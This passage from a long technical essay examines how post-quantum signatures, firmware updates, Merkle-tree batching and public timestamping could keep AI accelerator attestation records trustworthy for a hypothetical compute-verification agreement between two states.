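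This works only if the two schemes rely on different mathematics. Aigis-sig, a lattice signature similar in design to ML-DSA, won a first prize in a Chinese competition in 2020. If China standardised a similar scheme, a record signed with both that scheme and ML-DSA would satisfy two governments, but an improved version of the November attack could break both signatures at once.

The chip maker would also have to cooperate. An American company might refuse to build a Chinese scheme into its processors, or might need its government's permission. State B's inspectors could instead sign each report with their own scheme when they receive it. Their signature would show what they received, but not that a chip produced it, so the chip's own signature would still have to be secure when the report arrived.

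Hash-based signatures may be the easiest for both governments to accept. SLH-DSA can be built on different hash functions, and FIPS 205 already allows two families: SHA-2, which the NSA designed, and SHAKE, which came from a European team that won an open competition. State B could run the same design with SM3, China's standard hash, although the result wouldn't comply with FIPS 205. If the chips or the inspectors signed with more than one of these hash functions, the two governments would only have to agree that at least one of them is sound.

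## Moving attestation hardware to new signatures

A post-quantum signature scheme that two governments agree on protects a record only if a chip can sign with it. Accelerators often stay in service for five years or more, and makers permanently set part of the signing path at the factory. They can change other parts later with a download, and some of those changes would protect even records produced by chips that can never make a post-quantum signature.

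### What a maker can change after sale

NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a six-level certificate chain for BlueField-3, a processor that manages networking in AI servers. The top three certificates come with the firmware image, so an update can replace them. NVIDIA writes the fourth into write-protected memory during production. Each time the chip starts, it creates the last two, which contain hashes of its hardware configuration and firmware. It signs reports with the sixth certificate's key.

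An accelerator like the H100 has a similar mix of fixed and replaceable parts.

| Part of the signing path | Where it is | Can the maker change it after sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | Verifiers' software | Yes, by sending verifiers a new one |
| Certificates for the maker's authorities | Driver or firmware image | Yes |
| Program that signs reports | Usually firmware | Yes, if the boot code accepts the update |
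| Chip's identity key | Fuses | No |
| Code that checks the first firmware | Read-only memory | No |
| Maker's public key for that check | Read-only memory or fuses | Only if the chip has spare fuses for another key |

Spare fuses can hold a new key but not a new signature algorithm. If the boot code can only check ECDSA signatures, the first firmware it loads will need an ECDSA signature for as long as anyone uses the chip.

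Giving an old chip a post-quantum key that it can keep secret and that others have reason to trust is harder than making it sign fast enough. Speed is rarely a problem. Morgan Stern, who leads the NSA's work on quantum resistance, says in the agency's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the new algorithms can often run on existing hardware. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (El-Hadedy and Hwu, 2026) reports that software on a small Arm processor of the kind used in satellites makes an ML-DSA-44 signature in 0.89 milliseconds. A GPU's security processor could be a hundred times slower and still sign an hourly report easily.

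### A new key for an old chip

ML-DSA derives a key pair from a random 32-byte seed. An H100 already has a secret in its fuses, so firmware might hash that secret to get the seed. But if the secret is the chip's elliptic-curve private key, the ML-DSA key would not be safe from an attacker with a quantum computer, who could recover the elliptic-curve private key from the public key and repeat the hash.

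The new key has to come from a secret with no public counterpart. Some chips have one for other purposes, such as encrypting storage, but boot code often blocks access to such secrets before any updatable firmware starts. A chip could also generate a fresh random key if it can store the key safely while the power is off.

A chip that switches to ML-DSA needs a certificate for its new public key. The chip could sign that key with its old ECDSA identity key and send the key and signature to the maker, which would check the signature and issue a post-quantum certificate. This is secure only until a quantum computer can break ECDSA, because an attacker who recovered the chip's ECDSA private key could enrol their own ML-DSA key. The maker would therefore have to reach every installed chip before then and keep evidence of when each one enrolled.

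### New certificates for old keys

NVIDIA could create a post-quantum root and use it to sign a new certificate for the existing identity key of each H100 it has already sold. It could do this without touching the chips because it keeps the public half of every key. With ML-DSA-87, the signatures on 20,000 certificates would total about 93 megabytes.

This would stop State B from inventing 13,300 chips by recovering one authority's key. State A could still recover the keys of its own chips and rewrite its workload log, because those keys would use elliptic curves. But it would have to recover a key for each chip whose reports it wanted to alter, up to 20,000 in all. That is a large improvement for a change that requires no new hardware, although verifiers would have to reject the old chain after the break, since a forger could otherwise use it.

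### A second signature from outside the chip

The host computer or a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and signs on request) could also wrap each GPU report in its own post-quantum signature. It would check the chip's ECDSA signature and the nonce when the report arrived, then sign the whole report with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. This outer signature shows that whoever controls the outer key had the report, so its value depends on who that is. It does not strengthen the chip's own proof of identity.

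If the outer signing key belongs to State A, State B can no longer forge reports in State A's name, because it can't produce the outer signature. State A would also find it harder to disown a damaging report, because it would have to claim that someone stole its key. But State A could still recover a chip's ECDSA key in 2036, forge a log that shows less compute use, and add a genuine outer signature.

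If State B's inspectors hold the key, State A can't replace its log, but State B can fabricate evidence. Each report therefore needs an outer signature from both states, or one from a third party that both trust. The inspectors' module would have to be in the data centre or receive reports promptly, and have seals that State A couldn't open unnoticed. If someone had already broken the old signature scheme in secret, the module would accept and sign forged reports.

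NVIDIA already places a separate signer beside some of its chips. Its switch trays, which connect GPUs, contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and signs statements about the computer around it. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026), the private attestation key stays inside the TPM, and a four-level certificate chain links it to NVIDIA's root. The TPM's manufacturer certifies another key that proves ownership of the module, so a verifier who relies on such a signer has to trust that manufacturer as well as NVIDIA. Remote services also add a party to trust. Intel runs one that checks the processor and GPU together and issues a signed result, and someone reading that result in 2041 would have to believe that Intel had checked properly.

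### Checking firmware and signing reports

"Post-quantum secure boot" means that a chip checks the maker's signature on its firmware with a post-quantum scheme. The chip may still sign its own attestation reports with ECDSA. For example, Infineon's OPTIGA SLB 9672, a TPM launched in 2022, checks its firmware updates with XMSS, a hash-based scheme, but its attestation keys use RSA or elliptic curves.

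| Scheme for checking firmware | Scheme for signing reports | What a forger could do after ECDSA breaks |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | ECDSA | Use either of the attacks below |
| Post-quantum | ECDSA | Recover a chip's key and sign false reports on any computer |
| ECDSA | Post-quantum | Sign malicious firmware with the maker's recovered key and load it on a surviving chip |
| Post-quantum | Post-quantum | Neither |

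The attack in the third row needs a real chip, which State A has. It could keep a few 2028 accelerators in a warehouse and load its own firmware on them in 2036. Chips that mix firmware measurements into their attestation keys would limit the damage, because the malicious firmware would get a different key. But if that firmware could use the chip's identity key, it could certify any attestation key, and the resulting false reports would have genuine post-quantum signatures.

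D'Onghia and Lioy recommend different signature schemes for firmware and attestation reports. For firmware they prefer hash-based signatures, since the manufacturer signs and the device only has to verify. They also want a secure way to replace the public key inside the device. For reports they favour FALCON, now FN-DSA, because it signs and verifies quickly, and quick checks give an intruder less time. That makes sense for catching an intrusion as it happens. For an archive of reports meant to last until 2041, faster signatures bring little benefit, and a slower scheme with safer mathematics might be a reasonable choice.

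### Support in chips and standards

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists five networking chips that attest with SPDM 1.1, including the recent NVLink6 switch and ConnectX-9. The H100's attestation report uses the same version. SPDM 1.1 permits only RSA and ECDSA signatures, so a device that follows it can't sign a standard report with ML-DSA. DMTF, the industry group behind SPDM, added ML-DSA and SLH-DSA in 2025 with version 1.4.

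The new signatures can also be too large for older versions of SPDM. Version 1.1 stores the length of a certificate chain in 16 bits, which limits the chain to 65,535 bytes. A six-level chain with ML-DSA-87 keys and signatures fits, at about 43,000 bytes, but the same chain with SLH-DSA-256s exceeds the limit because its signatures alone take about 179,000 bytes.

AMD's processors sign reports on protected virtual machines with ECDSA on P-384, and the certificates above that key in the chain use 4,096-bit RSA. Intel's equivalent, TDX, uses ECDSA on the smaller P-256 curve. Both companies would have to change their report formats and certificate chains as well as their signing code. Valsorda said in April 2026 that he had heard of no progress on post-quantum attestation keys, a remark that applies to all three companies.

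P-256 became a more worrying choice in December. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) describes a disagreement between Hurst and Valsorda over the NSA's latest advisory, which still allows P-384 and RSA for root certificates. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Hurst points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the advisory would allow the same choices with or without a new attack. Hurst's reading needs fewer assumptions, but an archive would still have good reason to start with any host-processor evidence that relies on P-256.

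Caliptra is the most advanced design for new chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it as an open-source root of trust, a block of circuitry that chip makers can build into their processors to control startup and attestation. Version 1 signs with ECDSA on P-384 and can check firmware with the hash-based scheme LMS as well as ECDSA. Version 2 adds Adams Bridge, a circuit that El-Hadedy and Hwu describe as running ML-DSA-87 for a root of trust. Caliptra uses a one-way function to derive its ECDSA and ML-DSA identity keys separately from one random secret, so an attacker who recovered the ECDSA key with a quantum computer would learn nothing useful about the ML-DSA key.

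Building the algorithm into a circuit doesn't guarantee that the key stays secret. El-Hadedy and Hwu note that Adams Bridge hides its key from software in one operating mode, but that the design's published descriptions report no attempt to break this isolation from the host computer. In 2025 Karabulut and Azarderakhsh extracted a key from a version of Adams Bridge by measuring its power consumption about 10,000 times. State A could take that many measurements of its own chips in an afternoon, so an agreement would need chips that are better protected than that version.

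In 2025, the Trusted Computing Group, which maintains the TPM standard, added ML-DSA to a draft of version 1.85 of its TPM 2.0 library. However, a new standard or open-source design does not help chips that are already installed. Accelerators take several years to design and manufacture, so many of the chips State A uses in 2028 would come from designs begun before SPDM 1.4 existed.

### Deadlines for the move

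Most government deadlines fall after State A's training run.

| Body | Deadline | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, CNSA 2.0 | 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems |
| NSA, CNSA 2.0 | 31 December 2030 | Removal of equipment that can't support the new algorithms |
| NSA, CNSA 2.0 | 31 December 2031 | Use of the new algorithms, with some exceptions |
| US Executive Order 14412 | End of 2030 | Key exchange in the most important federal systems |
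| US Executive Order 14412 | End of 2031 | Signatures and other authentication in the same systems |
| NIST, 2024 draft plan | After 2030 | RSA-2048 and similarly weak keys deprecated |
| NIST, 2024 draft plan | After 2035 | All RSA and elliptic-curve signatures disallowed |
| EU roadmap, 2025 | End of 2030 | High-risk uses |
| EU roadmap, 2025 | End of 2035 | Medium-risk uses, and as many low-risk uses as feasible |
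| UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025 | 2031 | Highest-priority systems |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025 | 2035 | All systems |
| Google | 2029 | Its own systems |

The dates for CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms, come from EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The Google date comes from Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), which also reports that a 2026 executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. According to Bin Junaid's *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management for SME* (2026), the order sets 2030 for key exchange but allows another year for authentication, which is the deadline that matters for attestation, and the same dates bind federal contractors.

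Bin Junaid says authentication is harder to migrate than encryption and less far along. Encryption is further along on the web, where Cloudflare said that 73% of its human traffic was post-quantum encrypted on 1 December 2026. A browser and a website can switch to new encryption once both have new software. A new signature scheme also needs new keys, certificates and roots, and verifiers that accept them.

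None of these deadlines requires a commercial data centre to buy accelerators with post-quantum attestation. The 2027 rule covers national security systems, and a private AI developer training a model in 2028 would probably be outside it. The rule may still help indirectly, because a chip maker that wants to sell to the US military has a reason to put the new algorithms in all its products. An AI agreement could set its own deadline for new chips, but the deadline would have to be based on when a chip's design begins rather than when the chip is sold.

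### The NSA's advice of 2 December 2026

The NSA told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing the AI companies' disclosures as well as quantum computers. Its press release (Design & Reuse, *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*) emphasizes firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which may be "difficult or impossible to ...". Buyers who don't ask for post-quantum protection now could have to replace the hardware later. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure.

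R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) describes the accompanying advisory as a six-step list that starts with an inventory of an organisation's cryptography. Otto reports that the advisory also tells organisations to sort through equipment they can't patch. An operator of 20,000 accelerators could start by asking the maker which algorithm the boot code uses to check firmware, which one signs reports, and whether the identity key comes from a secret that a quantum computer couldn't recover. The operator could then tell which chips could take a new key and which would need an outer signature.

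According to the press release, systems should have spare processing power and memory so that they can change algorithms again. NIST defines crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms, including those in hardware and firmware, without interrupting operations. A chip with ML-DSA fixed in its circuits would pass the NSA's 2027 test but could be stuck with that algorithm if someone improved the November lattice attack. A chip that can load a new signing program reduces that risk, but an attacker might make it revert to ECDSA, so its certificate should list the schemes that verifiers may accept.

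The same day, eight companies said they strongly supported the US guidance. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. They promised to help organisations and governments make the change "across the internet", but gave no dates and didn't mention hardware. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel aren't on the list, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own accelerators and could apply the guidance directly to AI chips.

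*NSA urges faster post-quantum cryptography rollouts amid AI advances* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Nicholas DiCola of Zero Networks, who thinks organisations can soon make a plan for moving to post-quantum cryptography but can't replace everything tomorrow. Operators of AI chips have even less freedom than most organisations, because only the chip maker can sign new firmware or certify new keys.

### Storing 43.2 million signatures

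State A's archive can easily store post-quantum signatures, even though they are longer than ECDSA signatures. Signatures on all 43.2 million reports take about 4 gigabytes with ECDSA on P-384, 200 gigabytes with ML-DSA-87 and 1.3 terabytes with SLH-DSA-256s. Even the largest set fits on one ordinary disk with the 133 gigabytes of measurements that the archive already has to keep.

State A could shrink the total size of its signatures by combining many reports in a Merkle tree and signing only the root. If each tree holds one hour's 20,000 reports, ninety days need 24 × 90 = 2,160 signatures, which take up 10 megabytes with ML-DSA-87 or 64 megabytes with SLH-DSA-256s.

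As with the trees in SLH-DSA, a verifier needs one extra hash for each level between a report and the root. A tree with 20,000 reports has 15 levels above the bottom, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and 2¹⁵ is 32,768, so each proof has 15 hashes, or 720 bytes with SHA-384. Storing a proof beside every report would take 31 gigabytes, but the archive can rebuild the proofs from the reports. It should also keep the 43.2 million report hashes, which take only 2 gigabytes, so that if it loses some reports, it can still prove that the others belong to the tree.

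If one tree covers all 20,000 chips, a server has to sign the root, because no single chip can attest to the others' reports. The verifier then has to trust whoever runs that server. State A can avoid this by giving each chip its own daily tree of 24 reports. Each chip signs one root a day, so nobody else has to vouch for where its reports came from.

| Scheme | A signature on every report | One signature per chip per day | One server signature per hour |
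|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-384 | 4 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.2 MB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 200 GB | 8 GB | 10 MB |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 1.3 TB | 54 GB | 64 MB |

A chip could also sign each report with ECDSA for immediate checking and add an ML-DSA-87 signature on the day's root at midnight. Together, the signatures would take about 12 gigabytes. Each report would depend on ECDSA alone for less than a day, but if the chip lost power before midnight, some reports might not get their post-quantum signature.

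Batching becomes necessary if inspectors want reports every second instead of every hour. State A's 20,000 chips would then produce about 156 billion reports in 90 days, and their ML-DSA-87 signatures would take up 720 terabytes.

### AMORT-V1

In *AMORT-V1*, Das, Agendia and colleagues (2026) built and tested a batching scheme for industrial controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. These controllers can stay in service for decades and may report their state every second. In earlier measurements on such devices, post-quantum signing took up 88% to 99% of the time for each attestation exchange.

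In AMORT-V1, a device and a central server (the "controller") use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key. The device computes a short tag, called a message authentication code (MAC), from each report and the key, and attaches it to the report. The server checks the MAC by recomputing it. The server adds each valid report to a Merkle tree and periodically signs a checkpoint containing the tree's root, the hash of the previous checkpoint, and the range of report numbers received from each device.

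Das and colleagues ran the server on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Computing a MAC and adding a report to the tree together took 2.81 microseconds. An ML-DSA-65 signature took 255 microseconds, and saving a record safely to storage took 4,240. The average cost per report is

2.81 + (time to sign + time to save) ÷ k,

where k is the number of reports in each checkpoint. With a separate ML-DSA-65 checkpoint for every report, the measured cost was 4,354 microseconds. With 4,096 reports per checkpoint it was 4.96, an 878-fold reduction. Most of that saving came from writing to storage less often. When the server didn't save its log, the reduction was only 90-fold. For SLH-DSA-128f, whose signatures took 31.5 milliseconds each, it was 2,979-fold.

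State A's hourly reports don't need to be signed in batches. A single Raspberry Pi that takes 4,354 microseconds to sign and save each report could finish 20,000 in 87 seconds. With SLH-DSA-128f, it would take about 12 minutes. If the reports came every second, the same machine couldn't keep up by signing them individually, but signing them in batches of 4,096 would take about a tenth of each second.

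Waiting for the next checkpoint delays the discovery of a missing report. In tests with 64 reports per checkpoint, the team detected an omission after a median of 36 reports and never after more than 64. With 4,096 reports per checkpoint, the median was 2,014. The team caught every omission it inserted, and comparing checkpoints exposed all 200 cases in which the server signed two conflicting histories. This comparison requires at least two parties to have copies, so a state that shows its checkpoints to nobody could still keep a second history ready.

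An attack test also exposed a flaw in an earlier revision. The server could replace a device's report 3 with some other report in the tree and still list reports 1 to 5 as received, with the expected total and no gap in the numbers. The team fixed this by adding a separate root for each device's reports. Only someone who has those reports can recompute the root, so State B would need copies of the reports from State A's chips to notice the swap.

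A MAC is also weak evidence because the server has the shared key and could have produced the report and the tag itself. To show a third party that a report came from the device, AMORT-V1 adds a second tag, made with a key that the server doesn't have yet. The device hashes a random secret repeatedly to make a chain of keys, then gives the server only the final hash, called the anchor. It uses the keys in reverse order and reveals each one only after a signed checkpoint has fixed the report. An auditor hashes the revealed key back to the anchor and recomputes the tag. This takes 2.95 microseconds per report when the auditor checks the reports in order.

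A third party still has to know that the anchor came from the device. In the published protocol the device signs nothing. The server signs the record that contains the anchor, so a dishonest server could invent a device's secret, publish the matching anchor and produce a whole set of reports that pass the audit. If State A ran the server, each chip would have to sign its own anchor with a post-quantum key. Das and colleagues also describe a version in which the device signs a root over its own reports, as in the daily trees above. That version suits accelerators better, because signing adds little work for a chip that reports hourly.

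The revealed keys create a further risk for a long-lived archive because anyone can use them later to tag a false report. The tags are therefore convincing only if the checkpoint was signed before the keys were revealed. If ML-DSA broke in 2038, a forger could combine old revealed keys with a newly signed, backdated checkpoint. Signing the checkpoints with SLH-DSA would make this less likely, and with large batches the added overhead would be almost none per report.

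A device that restarts from an old saved state may reuse its report numbers. In 150 trials without hardware protection, the test devices reused 19,200 numbers, but with a counter in a TPM they reused none. The tests didn't cover attacks in which the owner extracts keys from the hardware, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that the measurements themselves are correct. Measuring can also take far longer than signing. Hashing the controllers' full software took 392 milliseconds, as long as about 1,500 ML-DSA-65 signatures, so inspectors who want a fresh measurement every second may find that hashing time limits them before signing time does.

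## What a timestamp proves about a record made before the break

Many of State A's chips may never get a post-quantum key. Their ECDSA reports from 2028 can still be good evidence in 2041 if State A can show that the reports existed before anyone could forge them. A timestamp is evidence that particular data existed no later than a stated time. A service called a timestamp authority can issue one by signing a hash of the data together with the current time. Publishing the hash in a log or newspaper also works if other people keep copies of it.

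### Tokens from a timestamp authority

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, is a standard for how an authority issues timestamps. Suppose State A wants to timestamp a file of reports. It hashes the file and sends the authority only the hash. The authority adds the current time, a unique serial number and an identifier for its security policy. It signs all of this with a key it uses only for timestamps and sends back the result, called a token. State A checks that the token contains the right hash and that the time agrees with its own clock.

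The authority never sees the file. The standard forbids it to name the customer in the token or to examine the hash beyond checking its length. A token therefore does not show who made the file or whether its contents are correct.

Someone who later checks a signed report first verifies the token's signature and confirms that the token covers the chip's signature. They then check that the chip's certificate was in force at the time given in the token and that the maker had not yet revoked it. All these checks depend on the date that the authority wrote.

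### Hashes in linked logs and newspapers

Ten years before that standard, Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, described a linking scheme designed to work even if the timestamping service is dishonest. The service numbers its certificates and includes information from each one in the next. If State A's file is request 501, its certificate includes the hash from request 500, and the hash of State A's file goes into certificate 502, which belongs to another customer. The service can't later insert a backdated file immediately before or after State A's, because State A and the other customer already hold certificates that don't include its hash.

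A sceptic can ask the next customer for certificate 502, then ask for 503, and continue for as long as they like. The service could still cheat by preparing a false chain longer than any sceptic would follow. Haber and Stornetta point out that the scheme doesn't depend on digital signatures to fix dates, although the service does sign its certificates.

Following a chain is slow, and customers lose their certificates. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed combining many documents in a Merkle tree and publishing only the root, for example in a daily newspaper advertisement that libraries would keep on microfilm. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber holding the New York Times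 with the current hash circled in red. To backdate a document to that week, someone would have to replace the newspaper in every library that kept it.

Modern transparency logs use growing Merkle trees in a similar way. The best-known logs record the certificates that authorities issue to websites, so that a bank can look for certificates in its name that it never requested. The operator of a log regularly signs a checkpoint containing the current root and the number of entries.

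### The argument from a timestamp to a genuine report

Bayer and colleagues also explained that if someone timestamps a document together with its signature while the signature scheme is secure, the pair remains good evidence after the scheme fails, because only the legitimate signer could have made the signature at that time. The long-term storage system proposed in *MoPS* (2017) likewise uses timestamps to distinguish signatures made before a key became insecure from later ones.

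For a chip's report and a time T, the argument has five premises:

1. The report, its signature and its certificates existed by T.
2. Nobody could forge any of those signatures at T.
3. The hash still binds the timestamp to that report and no other.
4. The evidence for T is itself still sound.
5. Nobody had stolen a signing key in the chain by T.

Therefore the chip signed the report with its own key.

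The conclusion follows if all five premises are true, so anyone who rejects the report has to dispute at least one of them, and each can fail in a different way.

### What the timestamp has to cover

A timestamp on an unsigned report does not prove when the report was signed. In 2028, State A could write a false workload log and have its hash timestamped without signing the log. In 2036, it could recover the chip's private key and sign the log. The timestamp would correctly show that the log existed in 2028, even though it was not signed until 2036.

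A timestamp on the signature alone is also risky, although Adams and colleagues describe that arrangement for ordinary signed messages. A forger can take an old ECDSA signature (r, s), write a false report with hash h′, and solve the checking equation for a public key that makes the two match:

Q′ = r⁻¹(sR − h′G),

where R is a point with horizontal coordinate r. An ordinary laptop can do this. The forger would still need a certificate saying that Q′ belonged to the chip, but after the break they could forge one by recovering the provisioner authority's key. The false report would then have a signature with a genuine timestamp from 2028. State A can prevent this by hashing the report, the signature and the whole certificate chain together.

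A timestamp proves only the latest date on which a record could have been made. Haber and Stornetta note that if time can pass between writing a document and timestamping it, no method can show that the document isn't older than its timestamp. This matters because NVIDIA's published claims don't include a signing time. If State A could choose its own nonces, it could have a chip sign a whole day's reports in a few minutes, then restart the chip with different firmware and use it for an undeclared training run.

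*Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes*, by Buldas, Laud and colleagues, describes a way to prove the earliest time a document could have been signed too. The signer timestamps a random number, includes that timestamp in the document, signs the document and then timestamps the signature. The signing must have happened between the two timestamps. State A's chips could prove the earliest time for each hourly report by using a fresh random number from State B as the nonce. A hash of State A's own latest records wouldn't work, because State A could prepare those records in advance.

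*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, proposes a similar method for arms control. North Korea would commit to a full list of its nuclear sites without revealing it all at once. Each entry would include a random number from the inspectors, which would show that North Korea prepared the entry after receiving the number.

### The unknown date of the break

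Suppose the public learns in 2035 that someone can recover P-384 keys. The date that matters is when anyone first could, which may be years earlier. A cautious reader would accept a timestamp only if

T < D − m,

where D is the date of the public discovery and m is the longest time that somebody could plausibly have kept the ability secret. A root that State A lodged in 2028 allows for a secret lead of about seven years. One lodged in 2033 allows for only two.

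There is no agreed value for m. The IBM designers of DES, a US encryption standard of the 1970s, knew about a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academic researchers published it in 1990. The same 16-year margin before a 2035 discovery would put every signature since 2019 in doubt, including all of State A's. That margin is too cautious for a quantum computer, because a machine that could break P-384 in 2019 would have needed thousands of times as many qubits as any publicly known machine had. The margin is less clearly too cautious for a mathematical discovery, which requires no unusual hardware.

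The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 are an example of this uncertainty. Anthropic and OpenAI date the discovery only to "recent months", and according to Martin, Britain's cyber agency learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. At least two companies and two governments therefore knew before the public did. If one of the weaknesses made P-384 signatures forgeable, State A's reports would have been doubtful from the day the chips signed them. A 2028 timestamp couldn't remove that doubt, but a post-quantum signature in the same timestamped file still could.

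### Two reports with one hash

If an honest party lodged a hash in 2028, finding a new file that matches it should remain infeasible, as discussed in the section on quantum forgery. This protection is weaker if State A was dishonest from the start, because it might have prepared two versions of a record with the same hash before lodging that hash.

Haber and Stornetta recognised this danger in 1991. People who sign documents usually want their signatures to be secure, but a dishonest customer of a timestamping service may prefer a hash function whose collisions are easy to find. The agreement should therefore specify the hash function, and State A shouldn't be able to substitute another.

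They also suggested that collisions would be harder to exploit if both documents had to make sense, since they estimated that only about one in 128ᴺ strings of N bytes is acceptable English. This would help with a contract but not much with an attestation record, because a 48-byte measurement field can hold any value, and a large model has billions of weights whose last digits State A could adjust without changing how the model behaves. File formats can also hide such adjustments. Philippe and colleagues cite two PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash that researchers produced in 2017.

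State B's random number can make this fraud much harder if the chip hashes the number before anything else. State A could then start looking for a collision only after receiving the number, and would have to finish before the deadline for lodging the root. The firmware would also have to put the number before the weights when it hashes a snapshot. Adding the number at the end wouldn't help with SHA-2, which processes data one block at a time. Once two files of equal length have reached the same internal state, adding the same number to both leaves their hashes equal.

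The two states could also each choose a hash function and lodge both hashes. State A would then need two files that collide under both functions. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining hash functions so that the result is secure if either one is. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) built a warhead-tracking system that combines the American SHA family with Russia's GOST family.

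### Backdated tokens

A timestamp token signed with RSA or an elliptic curve has the same weakness as the chip's report. In 2036, State A could alter its workload log and sign it again with the chips' recovered keys. It could then recover the timestamp authority's private key from the public key in the authority's certificate, and use it to sign a new token dated 2028. It could copy the time and serial number from the genuine token, then destroy the original. With the same recovered key, State A could replace every token that the authority had signed with it.

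Adding a classical timestamp to a classical signature means that a quantum forger has to break only one more key. Revoking the timestamping authority's certificate doesn't solve the problem. Under RFC 3161, an authority can retire a key and keep its earlier tokens valid, but a verifier identifies those tokens by the dates in them, and a forger can choose the dates in forged tokens.

Adams and colleagues suggest two precautions in case an authority's key leaks, one of which is for the authority to keep a record of every token it issues. A forged token would then contradict the record, provided that State A couldn't alter the record too. In that case, the evidence for the report's date comes mainly from the record, not the token's signature. Buldas and colleagues say it is widely accepted that a secure timestamping system can't rely solely on keys or other secret information.

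The other precaution is a token from a second authority. A thief would then have to steal both keys, but the second token helps against a quantum computer only if its authority uses a scheme that the computer can't break. Bouncy Castle (2025), a cryptographic software project, discusses moving timestamp services from RSA and ECDSA to ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. An SLH-DSA token would probably survive a break in 2035, but anyone who stole the authority's key before 2041 could still use it to backdate tokens.

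Having many signers doesn't remove the weakness either. In a second scheme by Haber and Stornetta, the hash of the document selects a random group of other customers, who sign it as witnesses. If half of all customers are corrupt and the hash selects 100, a cheat would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ hashes to get a group of only accomplices. After the break, a cheat wouldn't need accomplices, because a quantum computer that took 20 minutes per key could recover the keys of 100 honest witnesses in about 33 hours.

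### Keys stolen before the timestamp

A timestamp can't show whether someone already had a chip's key at T. If State A had already extracted keys from its own chips in a laboratory, it could sign false reports throughout the 2028 run, include State B's random numbers in them and lodge every root on time. The other four premises would be true, but the chips wouldn't have signed those reports.

A verifier can at least check whether the maker had revoked any of the certificates by T. Adams and colleagues mention that a policy can give signers time to report a stolen key, and that nobody should treat a signature as final until that time has passed. This protects an honest owner whose key is stolen, but it doesn't help against State A, which wouldn't report itself.

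A timestamp makes false claims of theft harder. Suppose State A lodges a report's hash in 2028, then says in 2041 that thieves took its chips' keys in 2031. A theft in 2031 wouldn't cast doubt on the 2028 report. To disown the report because of theft, State A would have to say that the keys were stolen before it lodged the hash and explain why it didn't mention the theft at the time.

### Three versions of State A's archive

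Suppose that P-384 and RSA-2048 signatures both become forgeable in 2035, and that nobody could forge either before then. State A could have kept its archive in any of three ways.

| What State A kept from 2028 | What dates the reports | What a forger needs after 2035 | Still reliable in 2041? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed reports only | Nothing | The chips' keys, or one certificate authority's key | No |
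| Signed reports and daily RSA tokens | The timestamp authority's signature | The same keys and the timestamp authority's key | No, unless others kept copies of the tokens |
| Signed reports and daily roots that State B received and newspapers published | Copies of the roots | Different reports with the same root, or control of every copy | Yes |

In the third version, State A puts each day's 480,000 reports, with their signatures and certificates, into a Merkle tree. It sends the root to State B the same evening and publishes it. The 90 roots total 4,320 bytes, so State B could print them on a few sheets of paper.

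In 2041, State A can prove the date of any report by producing it along with the 19 hashes (912 bytes) that connect it to that day's root. An inspector recomputes the root and compares it with State B's copy and the newspaper. The inspector should insist on exactly 19 hashes, because a program that accepts proofs of any length might accept two joined hashes from inside the tree as a report. The inspector then checks the chip's ECDSA signature, which needs to have been unforgeable only on the evening State A lodged the root.

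The root doesn't need a signature because people who had it in 2028 can show that it existed then. Recovering a private key with a quantum computer wouldn't change a copy of the root printed in a newspaper and kept in a foreign library. *Two-tier blockchain timestamped notarization with incremental security* (2019) explains that in timestamping schemes of this kind, a document's authenticity depends only on the integrity of the public store of roots. *Aca 2.0* (2014) describes a commercial system that makes timestamps without relying on secret keys, on the grounds that the timestamps will remain secure against quantum computers.

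Someone has to keep copies of the roots. State B has a strong reason to, because the roots prevent State A from rewriting its log. However, if the reports support State A, State B might prefer to lose the roots or claim that it received different ones. After 2035, a receipt that State B signed with a classical signature wouldn't settle which roots it received, because State A could have forged the receipt. Publishing the roots solves this problem, and keeping copies in several neutral countries would make it even harder for either side to dispute them.

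State A can lodge roots without revealing its reports, but it should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Proving one report's date reveals the hash of the entry next to it, and if that entry were easy to guess, State B could hash its guesses until one matched.

The published roots also limit what State B can do. If State B forges reports in 2041 from 13,300 invented chips, it can't connect them to any root from 2028. It could respond that State A had left those chips out of the tree. State A couldn't refute this with the roots alone, but State B would have no evidence that its reports predated the break. State B would have the same problem with a genuine report that an informant leaked in 2029, so it should publish a hash of any such material upon receiving it.

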